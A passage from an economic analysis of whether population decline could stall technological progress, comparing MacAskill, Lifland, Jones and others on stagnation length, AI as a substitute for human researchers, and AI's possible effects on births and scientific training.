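The one-in-ten case contributes 1,000 of those 1,180 years. The table shows how the average changes with that chance, assuming stagnation otherwise lasts 200 years.

| Chance of 10,000 years | Average length | Share of the average from the long case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 years | 0% |
| 1% | 298 years | 34% |
| 2% | 396 years | 51% |
| 5% | 690 years | 72% |
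| 10% | 1,180 years | 85% |

In every row, the most likely length is still 200 years. The average also depends on the length of the long case, and a 1 percent chance of 100,000 years would add about 1,000 years to the average.

Lifland expects stagnation to last 600 years on average and puts the chance of it lasting ten thousand years or more below 2 percent. If he gave a full 2 percent to exactly ten thousand years, the other cases would have to average about 400 years for the overall average to be 600. His typical stagnation is therefore longer than the one in MacAskill's example, although his average is shorter. They disagree mainly about whether stagnation could last thousands of years.

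MacAskill sees several ways stagnation could last a very long time. A single global culture or a world government might be hostile to science. A much smaller population would make it harder for any one society to restart progress. Repeated catastrophes might also keep interrupting recovery. Lifland gives less than a 5 percent chance to a culture that stays uniform for millennia, partly because a stagnant world would lack the technology to enforce uniformity. He adds that a very long population decline would also need a uniform culture, because otherwise groups with high fertility would come to dominate. If he is right, lasting cultural uniformity and very long population decline are largely the same risk, and counting them separately would exaggerate the chance of a very long stagnation.

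Lifland finds repeated catastrophes the most plausible route to a long stagnation, but they don't fit well with MacAskill's 35 percent estimate of the chance of stagnation. MacAskill puts a major catastrophe in its own category among his four paths, so that estimate excludes catastrophes, and it is inconsistent to include them when estimating how long stagnation would last.

Stagnation could last for centuries even if a society with high fertility did emerge. MacAskill points out that rebuilding a large enough population would take so long that new technology would make a country richer only after hundreds of years. Jones's equation can illustrate the delay, using β = 3, λ = 1 and a population that falls by 1 percent a year for 200 years and then grows by 2 percent a year. When the population starts to grow again, technology is growing by only 0.04 percent a year. Its growth rate takes another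 115 years to reach 0.25 percent, by which time there are about a third more people than before the decline. In all, growth is below 0.25 percent a year for about 260 years and below 0.5 percent for about 370.

This calculation assumes that the new population does as much research per person as the old one, but it might do less. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson expects population to rise again through insular, high-fertility groups such as the Amish, who would lose little by resisting innovation when hardly any was taking place. He thinks such groups would probably discard many present-day values and inventions, so population could recover long before research did.

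Multiplying the chance of stagnation by its average length gives the expected years of stagnation, a rough way to compare the authors' estimates. MacAskill's estimates of 35 percent and 1,180 years give about 410 expected years, while Lifland's give 30. Assuming an 80 percent chance of transformative AI lowers MacAskill's figure to about 120 years, because it reduces the chance of stagnation but not its length.

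Expected years of stagnation are a poor measure of harm if stagnant societies differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Critics of MacAskill's case argue that the danger depends on the technology a society has when progress stops, and that people could give up any technologies they could not use safely. Countries have so far refrained from cloning people, for example. But giving up coal and oil would have been far harder in a world stuck with the technology of the 1920s, because its economy depended on them.

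### The facts in dispute

The chance of stagnation this century depends mostly on whether AI can take over research before the number of human researchers falls very far, and whether it will be cheap enough for wide use. If it can't, the speed of the slowdown depends on how quickly ideas are getting harder to find and whether official statistics have missed a large part of recent progress. It also depends on when world population peaks and whether fertility then stays below replacement. The main uncertainty about how long stagnation would last is whether one culture or government could prevail everywhere for thousands of years without advanced AI to keep it in place.

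## The case that AI replaces the missing researchers

Jones's ceiling on progress assumes that only people search for ideas. If machines can search too, the N in the idea production function includes their work and can rise while the population falls. Suppose people do 99 percent of research today and their numbers shrink by 1 percent a year, while machines do the other 1 percent and their output grows by 10 percent a year. Total research effort falls to 88 percent of today's level after about 22 years, then returns to today's level by about year 36. By year 50 it is 77 percent higher than today, and machines do two-thirds of the work. This example assumes that machine research is a perfect substitute for human research, and most of the disagreement about AI and growth is over whether it would be.

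### What it takes to continue, and what it takes to accelerate

Even a constant amount of machine research, kept up forever, would remove the ceiling, because total future research would no longer be finite. But progress would still keep slowing, as it does with a constant population.

To keep technology growing by 1 percent a year with β = 3 and λ = 1, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year. If the number of human researchers falls by 1 percent a year, AI has to raise research effort per human researcher by about 4 percent a year, doubling it about every 17 years.

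Growth accelerates only if there is a feedback loop from better technology to more research. Suppose each 1 percent improvement in technology raises research effort by m percent, because machines become better at research and a richer economy buys more of them. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λm − β), so it rises over time if λm is greater than β and falls if λm is smaller. With β = 3 and λ = 1, a 1 percent improvement in technology has to raise research effort by more than 3 percent for growth to accelerate. A loop that strong looked implausible when a richer economy could only hire more people. It is easier to imagine with machines, since progress could make each machine researcher cheaper and more capable.

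### Centuries of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The paper uses the same idea production function, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Human research effort has been growing by about 4 percent a year, which gives technology growth of 1.25 percent a year in this equation.

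Fitting a century of such progress into a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. Effort first has to jump about 21.5-fold, rather than tenfold, to make technology grow ten times as fast, because at λ = 0.75 extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work. It then has to grow by 40 percent a year, or about 29-fold over ten years, to hold that speed as ideas get harder to find. Without the initial jump, effort would have to roughly double every year.

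MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow much faster than that. They estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year. Their conservative scenario starts when AI does as much research as all human researchers combined. It assumes that the largest training runs have stopped growing by then and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Even so, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Over that decade, technology advances to around 50 times its starting level, which would take more than 300 years at the usual rate.

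Preventing stagnation would take far less. If the same ten-million-fold increase were spread over a longer period, it could hold technology growth at 1 percent a year for about 500 years, whatever happened to the human population. That growth would not last forever, because machine researchers need chips and electricity, and progress would slow again if the supply of those stopped growing and software stopped improving.

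The calculation assumes that research requires only thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for laboratory equipment, physical labour and slow experiments such as drug trials would hold progress back. But they reply that fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, could raise the average rate of progress enough on their own. AI researchers could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the remaining experiments.

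They also test a more pessimistic assumption, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which growth depends on the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times the effort then raises technology growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, still above the 15 percent needed for a century of progress in a decade. That calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once it is included. With β at 2.4, growth under this assumption would fall below 1 percent a year after a century, even if research effort kept growing fivefold every year. So the claim that machine researchers could sustain progress indefinitely depends on how well research can be split among many researchers working at once.

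### Weak links

MacAskill and Moorhouse average progress over all fields, so fast fields can make up for slow ones. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, instead compares the economy to a chain only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle, no matter how good its other parts were. In economics, the weak links are tasks that machines cannot yet do, which limit total output however cheap everything else becomes. Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

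Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε))

Here ε (epsilon) measures how easily plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When ε is below 1, every task is essential. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so with ε at 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Cognitive work that a person could do remotely might account for a third of GDP, and unlimited amounts of it would raise GDP by just under a fifth if ε is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's published essay, gives a similar gain of 19 percent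 from automating half of all inputs. The formula produces that figure if ε is 0.2.

These are one-time gains from doing today's tasks more cheaply. They leave out any new ideas the machines might find, so they don't show whether AI would prevent stagnation. To address that question, Jones and Tonetti build a second model in which automation produces ideas, and ideas lead to more automation. In this model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so weak links slow it too.

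If automation continues as it has in American private business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. If all machines start improving as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The equations no longer describe a real economy at that point, but the result shows that growth keeps accelerating.

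The dates are provisional. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* summarizes a February 2026 presentation of the work, in which full automation led to infinite income in about two centuries. The much earlier date in the March version comes from the scenario based on computers. In Jones's slides from May, growth in that scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040.

### What happens to the model when population falls

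Jones and Tonetti assume that population grows by 1 percent a year, so their scenarios don't directly test whether AI could make up for a shrinking one. Their equations can be used for that, however. They measure the strength of the feedback loop with a number, Φ (phi). If Φ is below 1, long-run growth in income per person is

Φ × n/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit, even with a constant population. Their figures give a Φ of 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. In the table, the middle column gives their results and the last column applies the same equations to a population that falls by 1 percent a year.

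| Tasks that machines take over | Long-run growth, population rising 1% a year | Long-run growth, population falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Accelerates without limit | Same, if automation gets that far before progress fades |
| Nearly all, with the private business figures (Φ = 0.95) | 19% a year, reached very slowly | Fades to zero |
| Nearly all, with the computer figures (Φ = 2.06) | Accelerates without limit | Same, if ideas are growing by more than about 0.3% a year |
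| All but 3% | About 0.5% a year | Fades to zero |

The 19 percent in the second row therefore depends on a growing population. When population shrinks, a Φ just above 1 isn't enough, because the loop has to make up for the loss of people as well as the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If the stock of ideas is growing by 1 percent a year when the decline begins, Φ has to be above about 1.33. A weaker loop would raise the ceiling and delay stagnation, but progress would still stop. The same equations suggest that the loop could also start too late. With the computer figures, acceleration fails if the growth of ideas has already dropped below about 0.3 percent a year.

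AI might also only keep growth at 2 percent for a while, the more modest outcome Jones described in his 2025 talk. He suspects that earlier inventions such as electricity and the internet did the same. He calls this the Red Queen theory in slides on the same subject (Jones 2025), because research has to go faster and faster just to keep growth steady. With β = 3 and λ = 1, an invention that made research 4.5 times as productive would hold technology growth at 1 percent for about 50 years if the number of researchers stayed constant. If the number of researchers fell by 1 percent a year, the same invention would hold growth at that rate for about 38 years.

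### Critics who expect faster automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves every task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would direct research at whichever task was holding up production, because that would be most profitable. He adds that a single stock of ideas can't represent AI that specifically improves AI. He suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment. These workers would directly relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model. Coey admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

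Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth at 30 percent or more by 2040, more than twice the 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and thinks this explains nearly all of his disagreement with Jones. The remaining weak links would be things like energy supply instead of human labour. He notes that Jones's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many kinds of tasks.

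He bases this partly on how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete has grown, and he assumes that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. This is the weakest step, because success at software tasks is only indirect evidence that AI will be able to rewire a building or care for a confused patient at night. But growth of either 13 or 30 percent would rule out stagnation. The disagreement matters here only if machines still can't do some essential part of research when human researchers become scarce.

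### What AI could do in research by 2026

The best evidence that AI can do research comes from AI companies' accounts of their own work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

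OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

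METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. MacAskill and Moorhouse relied on an estimate that this length doubled about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. By May, METR considered its results unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so its tests can't show whether AI can carry out a research project lasting months.

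Independent tests show a gap between writing code and doing good research. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to generalize from. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in a study MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. This is what one would expect if the remaining human tasks were now limiting output.

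AI has automated programming more than any other part of research. There is much less evidence that it can choose a worthwhile question or recognize a poor answer. The need for experiments also limits how much AI can speed up research, and this limit varies by field. An experiment in AI research usually means running a program, which mainly takes computing power and time, but a drug trial needs patients and often years of observation. AI could therefore speed up AI research a great deal and still do little for medicine or energy.

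### Feedback loops and self-sustaining acceleration

Even complete automation of AI research would not guarantee acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that most technologies arguably have feedback loops, in which what a system produces today helps to improve it tomorrow. They reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI systems speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power for training, or other outside inputs. Whether this happens depends on how much further progress each improvement makes possible.

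MacAskill and Moorhouse use the photocopier as an example of a feedback loop that fades. Photocopiers saved researchers trips to the library, including the researchers designing better photocopiers, but the feedback faded almost at once. The same could happen with AI if one generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the next, that generation improved its successor by only 50 percent, and the gains kept shrinking. They put the chance of an accelerating feedback loop in AI software at roughly even.

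Stagnation could be avoided if people keep building more computers, because outside investment can then make machine research effort grow fast enough for steady progress. Machines must also be able to do all the essential parts of research, or people must be able to do the rest without holding up the work. The 2026 evidence makes large amounts of cheap machine research look likely, but it gives far less support to the idea that the human part won't limit progress.

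### AI dates and the population peak

Most forecasts put highly capable AI before the population peak, even on the earlier projection of about 2056. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably match humans' total research effort within two decades. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical forecast for the first general AI system moved from mid-2030 to October 2032 between February 2025 and July 2026.

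Slower forecasts leave less time between AGI and the population peak. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected AGI in 2050, if it arrives before 2100. That is only six years before the earlier projected peak. But progress would take a century or more to fade, so AI could arrive several decades late and still have a large research workforce to build on.

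The two sets of dates also refer to different things. An AI that passes a test of general ability might still be too expensive for most laboratories, or depend on people to run experiments. AI could also change the demographic forecasts. Sumner's *Fertility and the AI event horizon* suggests that rapid AI progress could make all social trends, including fertility, impossible to forecast beyond a certain point.

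### Could a pause in AI development cause stagnation?

The risk that slowing AI would lose Hanson's race against economic decline depends on how much more research it would take to reach human-level AI. When population starts to fall by 1 percent a year, 100 years' worth of research remains if λ = 1. The table shows how much would be left after a complete halt to AI research starting then, assuming that AI otherwise keeps a constant share of all research.

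| Length of the halt | Research still to come afterwards, in years of work at the initial scale |
|---|---|
| No halt | 100 |
| 2 weeks | 99.96 |
| 5 years | 95 |
| 20 years | 82 |
| 50 years | 61 |
| 100 years | 37 |

A 20-year halt would permanently prevent human-level AI only if developing it took between 82 and 100 years' worth of research. If it took less, AI would still arrive, but later, and if it took more, AI would never have arrived even without the halt. A halt in 2026 would matter even less, because about 30 years of full-scale research would remain before the earlier population peak.

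Companies' pauses in 2026 were far shorter and narrower. In August, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Each pause delayed research at one company by well under a year, so they had almost no effect on the risk that Hanson describes.

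OpenAI's next pause had no fixed end. The Associated Press reported in September that the company would resume training its latest models only when it was confident in additional safeguards. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A pause without an end date could become a permanent ban, though neither OpenAI's pause nor Amodei's proposal is one.

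Hanson's concern is strongest here. A reader on Overcoming Bias quotes him as writing that people have "typically just blocked change indefinitely" and asks which changes he means. Human cloning might be one, but AI has many more commercial and military uses, so a country would give up much more by keeping a ban on it.

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that the best course for people alive today would often be to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Such a pause could not make the world miss Hanson's deadline, because people would already know how to build the AI. A permanent halt before AGI is developed could make the world miss it, if every country able to develop AI kept to the halt for several generations. People could still end the halt during that time, but the longer they waited, the fewer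 researchers they would have to finish the work.

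## The case that AI lowers births and human research effort

AI could also make stagnation more likely. AI systems that keep people company, fill junior posts and answer everyday questions could lead people to have fewer children or train fewer scientists. The argument also requires that these systems can't do research, because otherwise they could make up for the missing scientists.

### Ways AI could lower births

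The idea that AI companions will reduce births is a conjecture. Companions are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, and some users might find them satisfying enough to stop looking for a partner. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests more generally that having children becomes less attractive as other ways of spending time improve. He lists digitization and less socializing among the possible causes of low fertility, but offers no data on AI. A survey showing that companion users have fewer children wouldn't prove that companions reduce births, because people who would have stayed single anyway may use them most.

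For a rough estimate of the possible effect, suppose the world averages 1.6 children per woman, and AI companions lead 5 percent of women to have none when they would otherwise have had the average number. Fertility drops to 1.52, and the long-run population decline speeds up from about 0.9 to 1.1 percent a year. In Jones's formula with β = 3 and λ = 1, final income falls from 1.63 to 1.56 times today's level. The same drop would matter more if fertility were close to replacement, because it could turn a stable population into a shrinking one.

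Economists have measured the first step in the argument about insecure early careers. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, cites several studies that compare employment by age and by occupational exposure to AI, and find that junior workers have done relatively badly in the more exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers.

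The link from jobs to births is a conjecture. Many couples wait for steady work before having children, so difficulty starting a career could delay births. If the average age at childbirth rose by one year over a decade, the total fertility rate would be about 10 percent lower during that decade. The permanent loss could be much smaller. If a fifth of young people were heading for jobs exposed to AI, 19 percent of them failed to get one, and those who failed had half a child fewer on average, fertility would fall by only about 0.02 children per woman.

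Machine care might weaken another motive for having children, the hope of help in old age, though this too is conjecture. The effect would probably be largest where old people still depend on their families, since pensions and paid care have already weakened the motive elsewhere. Machine care could also raise births, because adults who no longer had to look after their parents would have more time for children of their own.

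Dougan argues that if a shrinking population made life worse, people might have more children again, but he expects machines and AI to prevent this by keeping living standards stable. He concedes that there is no evidence that births would recover this way. A shrinking population may not cause much hardship anyway, since incomes in Jones's model level off above today's and Weil expects low fertility to lower US living standards only slightly.

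### Ways AI could raise births

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* estimates how AI affects births through income, using a model in which wages, interest rates, saving and births all adjust to one another. A small, temporary improvement in AI at first raises output by about 0.11 percent and wages by 0.027 percent, while births rise only marginally. An increase in life expectancy, modelled as a shock of the same standard size, lowers births by about 0.2 percent because people save more for a longer retirement. Shocks to life expectancy account for 99.9 percent of the variation in fertility in the model. If AI improved medicine enough to lengthen lives, the resulting fall in births could therefore outweigh the small rise from higher income.

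The paper reports that the effects on wages and births change sign only if firms can replace labour with AI very easily, with an elasticity of substitution above about 3.03. This elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of AI to labour when their relative price changes by 1 percent. The paper assumes an elasticity of 2 and cites estimates for capital in general that mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.7.

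The household equations show where the extra births come from. With the paper's values for saving and survival, the number of children per household is

n = (1 + d/w) / (2.89 × κ)

Here w is the wage for working full time, d is income from owning firms, and κ (kappa) is the share of a household's time that each child takes, which the paper sets at 19.5 percent. Births fall slightly if only the wage rises, and they increase only if income from ownership grows faster than wages. Every working household in the model owns a share of the firms, but many young adults in reality own few shares or none, so this result is less reassuring outside the model.

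The model is a poor guide to the size of the effect. In it, raising children takes time but no money, so halving wages while leaving other income unchanged would raise births by about 11 percent. The model also counts each child as a new household, so its baseline of two children per household doubles the working population every generation. People live for two periods, work and retirement, but the paper uses saving and depreciation rates that are normal for a single year. That makes it unclear how long the effects would last.

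Household robots could have a larger effect by reducing κ, the time each child takes. In the same equation, a 10 percent cut in κ raises births by 11 percent, from 1.6 to about 1.78 children per woman. Raising fertility from 1.6 to 2.1 would take a cut of about 24 percent. But it is conjecture that robots would save parents that much time and that parents would use it to have another child. Robots can take over laundry and cooking more easily than the hours parents spend with a child, which some parents wouldn't want to give up.

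Better fertility medicine would help people who want children but can't have them. If treatments designed with AI let an extra 2 or 3 percent of women have two children each, fertility would rise by about 0.05 children per woman. Some of this gain could be lost if couples who trusted the treatments waited longer and then had fewer children than they had planned. The sizes of these effects are guesses, but the direct effect of better treatment would clearly be to raise fertility.

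AI could also change what parents spend on education. Economists since Gary Becker have described a trade-off between how many children a couple has and how much they invest in each. If AI made expensive degrees less valuable, each child would cost less, and young people who studied for fewer years might start families sooner. But if AI left only a few good jobs, parents might spend even more to help a single child get one. This effect on births is also conjecture. If births did rise because education had lost value, fewer people would have a reason to train as scientists.

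### Fewer junior posts

The best measurements of how AI use relates to the number of junior scientists on a team come from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They used a language model to find papers that relied on AI methods among 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, defined as those who had not yet led a project, which was 31 percent fewer than the 2.89 on other teams. The number of established scientists was only 11 percent lower.

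This does not show that AI is reducing the number of junior posts. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers a year, so they may work with as many juniors overall, spread over several smaller projects. Projects that analyse existing data may also need fewer people than laboratory work, with or without AI. Junior scientists who used AI were more likely to become project leaders, and their expected time to do so was 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't use it. Most of the data come from before the spread of chatbots, when AI in science usually meant older machine learning methods.

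In Ide's model, AI could harm training even if the number of junior jobs does not fall. Novices work beside an expert to learn skills that are hard to write down, and later become as good as the expert who trained them. For example, if the population is constant and each expert who takes novices needs four, the best quarter of experts can train the whole next generation. If machines take over some of the routine work and each expert needs only three novices, some novices move to weaker experts, and the best third now do the training. Output rises at once because machines do the routine work better and more experts can produce. But the next generation is less skilled than it would have been, and growth slows.

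Novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no savings and no lender will accept future skill as security. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. The result reverses if machines save experts so much time on supervision that the best of them can run more projects and train more people in total. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but he notes that no one has yet tracked which mentors the affected workers end up with.

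A falling population would partly offset this loss. At 1.6 children per woman, each generation would be 76 percent as large as the last, and the best quarter of experts could train everyone even if each took three novices. Ide's model also describes how existing skills spread through an economy and doesn't include researchers looking for new ideas. It applies to science only to the extent that scientists learn judgement at work from people who already have it.

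### Skills and shared knowledge

Experiments have found that AI can improve people's work without improving their own knowledge or skills. *Agentivism* (2026) summarizes studies in which students who had help from AI wrote stronger essays but revised less on their own and learned no more about the subject. In an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who wrote essays with a chatbot mostly could not quote from them afterwards, and did worse than others when they later had to write unaided. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this weak evidence because the study was small and short and used an artificial task. It is even weaker evidence about scientists, who spend years learning their field.

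Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what could happen if a whole society relied on AI in this way. Good decisions require general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns something about both, and other doctors benefit from the general part. If AI gives good advice on the particular case, the doctor has less reason to make the effort, and less general knowledge reaches everyone else. Because the world changes and old knowledge becomes outdated, general knowledge shrinks unless people keep adding to it. As it shrinks, effort becomes less useful, so people make even less of it.

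Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how sharply people cut their effort when they gain less from it. When little general knowledge is left, halving that knowledge cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. At an elasticity of 4, the effort people make also falls to a quarter. Above 4, their effort falls further, and the remaining knowledge is eventually lost. Even then, a society that starts with plenty of knowledge can keep it, unless AI advice becomes so accurate that collapse follows from any starting point. Below 4, knowledge settles at a level above zero, though more accurate AI lowers that level.

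An elasticity of 4 would be high, because it means a 10 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured the elasticity in this setting and that it probably differs between fields. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves expect effort to be less elastic in professions such as medicine, where everyone has to complete years of training. Most scientists also have to train for years.

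A shrinking population makes collapse easier in the model because fewer people pool what they learn, but the effect is weak. In very large communities, the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain depends on the logarithm of the population, so each halving lowers that accuracy by the same amount.

Programming offers the clearest sign that people share less of what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi cite a finding by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may be doing the same thinking in private chats, and may be using the time they save to work on harder problems whose solutions others can use. If people generally used their saved time that way, the mechanism in the model would fail.

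The economist's assumption of identical generations has also drawn criticism. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that older and younger people never overlap in the model, and argues that including this overlap would change its results on stability. The model is also hard to apply to basic science, because the laws of physics do not go out of date as knowledge of financial markets or current diseases does. Physics would collapse only if physicists forgot what they knew. It could more easily stagnate, because they would only have to stop adding to it.

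### Scientists converging on the same topics

AI may also affect which questions scientists choose. Hao and colleagues mapped papers as points in a mathematical space, placing similar topics close together, and measured how widely batches of papers spread out. Papers that used AI were 4.63 percent less spread out than others, and this narrowing appeared in more than 70 percent of about two hundred subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues found that data availability explained part of the pattern, because AI works best where data are plentiful.

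Such crowding would mean more duplicated work, and so a lower λ. But papers using AI made up only 0.75 percent of the total, so they can't yet have narrowed science as a whole by much. The comparison also can't fully establish that AI caused the difference, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge. Even if AI made every field 4.63 percent less productive, final income in Jones's model (with β = 3, λ = 1 and a 1 percent population decline) would fall only from 1.59 to 1.57 times today's level.

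But *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI are, on average, more novel both in how they combine earlier work and in what they study, and that they receive more citations. The benefits depend on how scientists use AI, and seem especially large when they adapt it to their field. Both findings can be true, because a paper can be novel even when many others address the same kind of problem.

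Dependence on a single AI system could narrow thinking in another way. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues show in a model that replacing several specialized systems with one global system makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one question. Like the slowdown in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, this is a theoretical result, with no estimate of how much research would slow.

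### How long AI could stay in between

AI needs only modest skill to reduce births or training. A companion has to be pleasant, and a machine that replaces a junior worker has to do routine tasks. Research is harder, but AI doesn't have to do all of it to make up for lost scientists. If their number fell by 31 percent, the rest would each have to produce 45 percent more to keep total output the same. AI can achieve such gains more easily where a computer can check the answer, as with mathematical proofs. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when AI can generate reliable new knowledge by itself, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though it may still settle at a low level. AI would probably take longest to make up for the loss in fields that depend on slow experiments and on judgement learned in the lab.

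Most of the forecasts discussed earlier put AI capable of such research between 2028 and 2050, which implies a gap of 2 to 25 years. A child born in 2027 would rarely start research before the early 2050s, so lower births would reduce the number of scientists only if the gap lasted longer than about 25 years. Lost training has a much faster effect, because people missing from junior posts today would have been leading projects within a decade.

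The table estimates the loss, in years of work by today's scientists, if 31 percent fewer people became scientists during the gap and recruitment then returned to normal. It assumes 40-year careers and an otherwise constant workforce. The 31 percent comes from Hao and colleagues' figures on team size and is a pessimistic guess at the effect on recruitment.

| Length of the gap | Research lost before the gap closes | Research lost over the missing scientists' full careers |
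|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 25 years | 2.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 50 years | 9.3 years | 15.5 years |
| 100 years | 24.8 years | 31 years |

The effects of a smaller generation of scientists would continue after the gap ended. After a 25-year gap, the workforce would be about 19 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been, and it would take another 40 years to recover fully. But if the gap ended because AI could do the research, most of the loss after that point would not matter. The loss during the gap could delay the AI itself, though only by about three years in the 25-year case.

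The danger is greater if AI stays at this middle level for 50 years or more. By then nearly everyone who trained before the gap would have retired, and if Ide is right, each new generation would have learned from weaker mentors than the one before. Lower births would also have started to reduce the number of scientists. Governments and universities would have decades to respond by funding junior posts that employers no longer needed, which is easier than raising the birth rate. They would have less reason to fund them if they kept expecting AI to take over the research within a few years.

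## Whether ideas are getting harder to find

How fast progress would fade and how much machine research would be needed to sustain it both depend on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Most of the evidence for a value near 3 comes from one study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared the growth of technology with the research behind it, for the United States as a whole and for several industries. Charles Jones co-wrote the study, so his 2022 model and his main evidence for β are not independent.

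"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. If 100 researchers raise the yield of a crop by 2 percent a year, and forty years later it takes 400 to do the same, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. The paper counts researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. This measure includes laboratories and equipment as well as people, and it doesn't rise just because scientists' salaries do.

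### Chips, crops and medicine

The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers kept up this growth of about 35 percent a year for decades. But Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining that growth now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7 percent a year, so it halved roughly every ten years.

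Crop yields in the United States also grew fairly steadily while seed research expanded. For corn, research productivity fell by about 10 percent a year between 1969 and 2009 if only research on the plant itself counts, such as breeding and genetic engineering, and by about 6 percent a year if research on protecting crops from weeds and pests counts too. Soybeans and wheat show the same pattern, but cotton's research productivity rose slightly on the wider measure.

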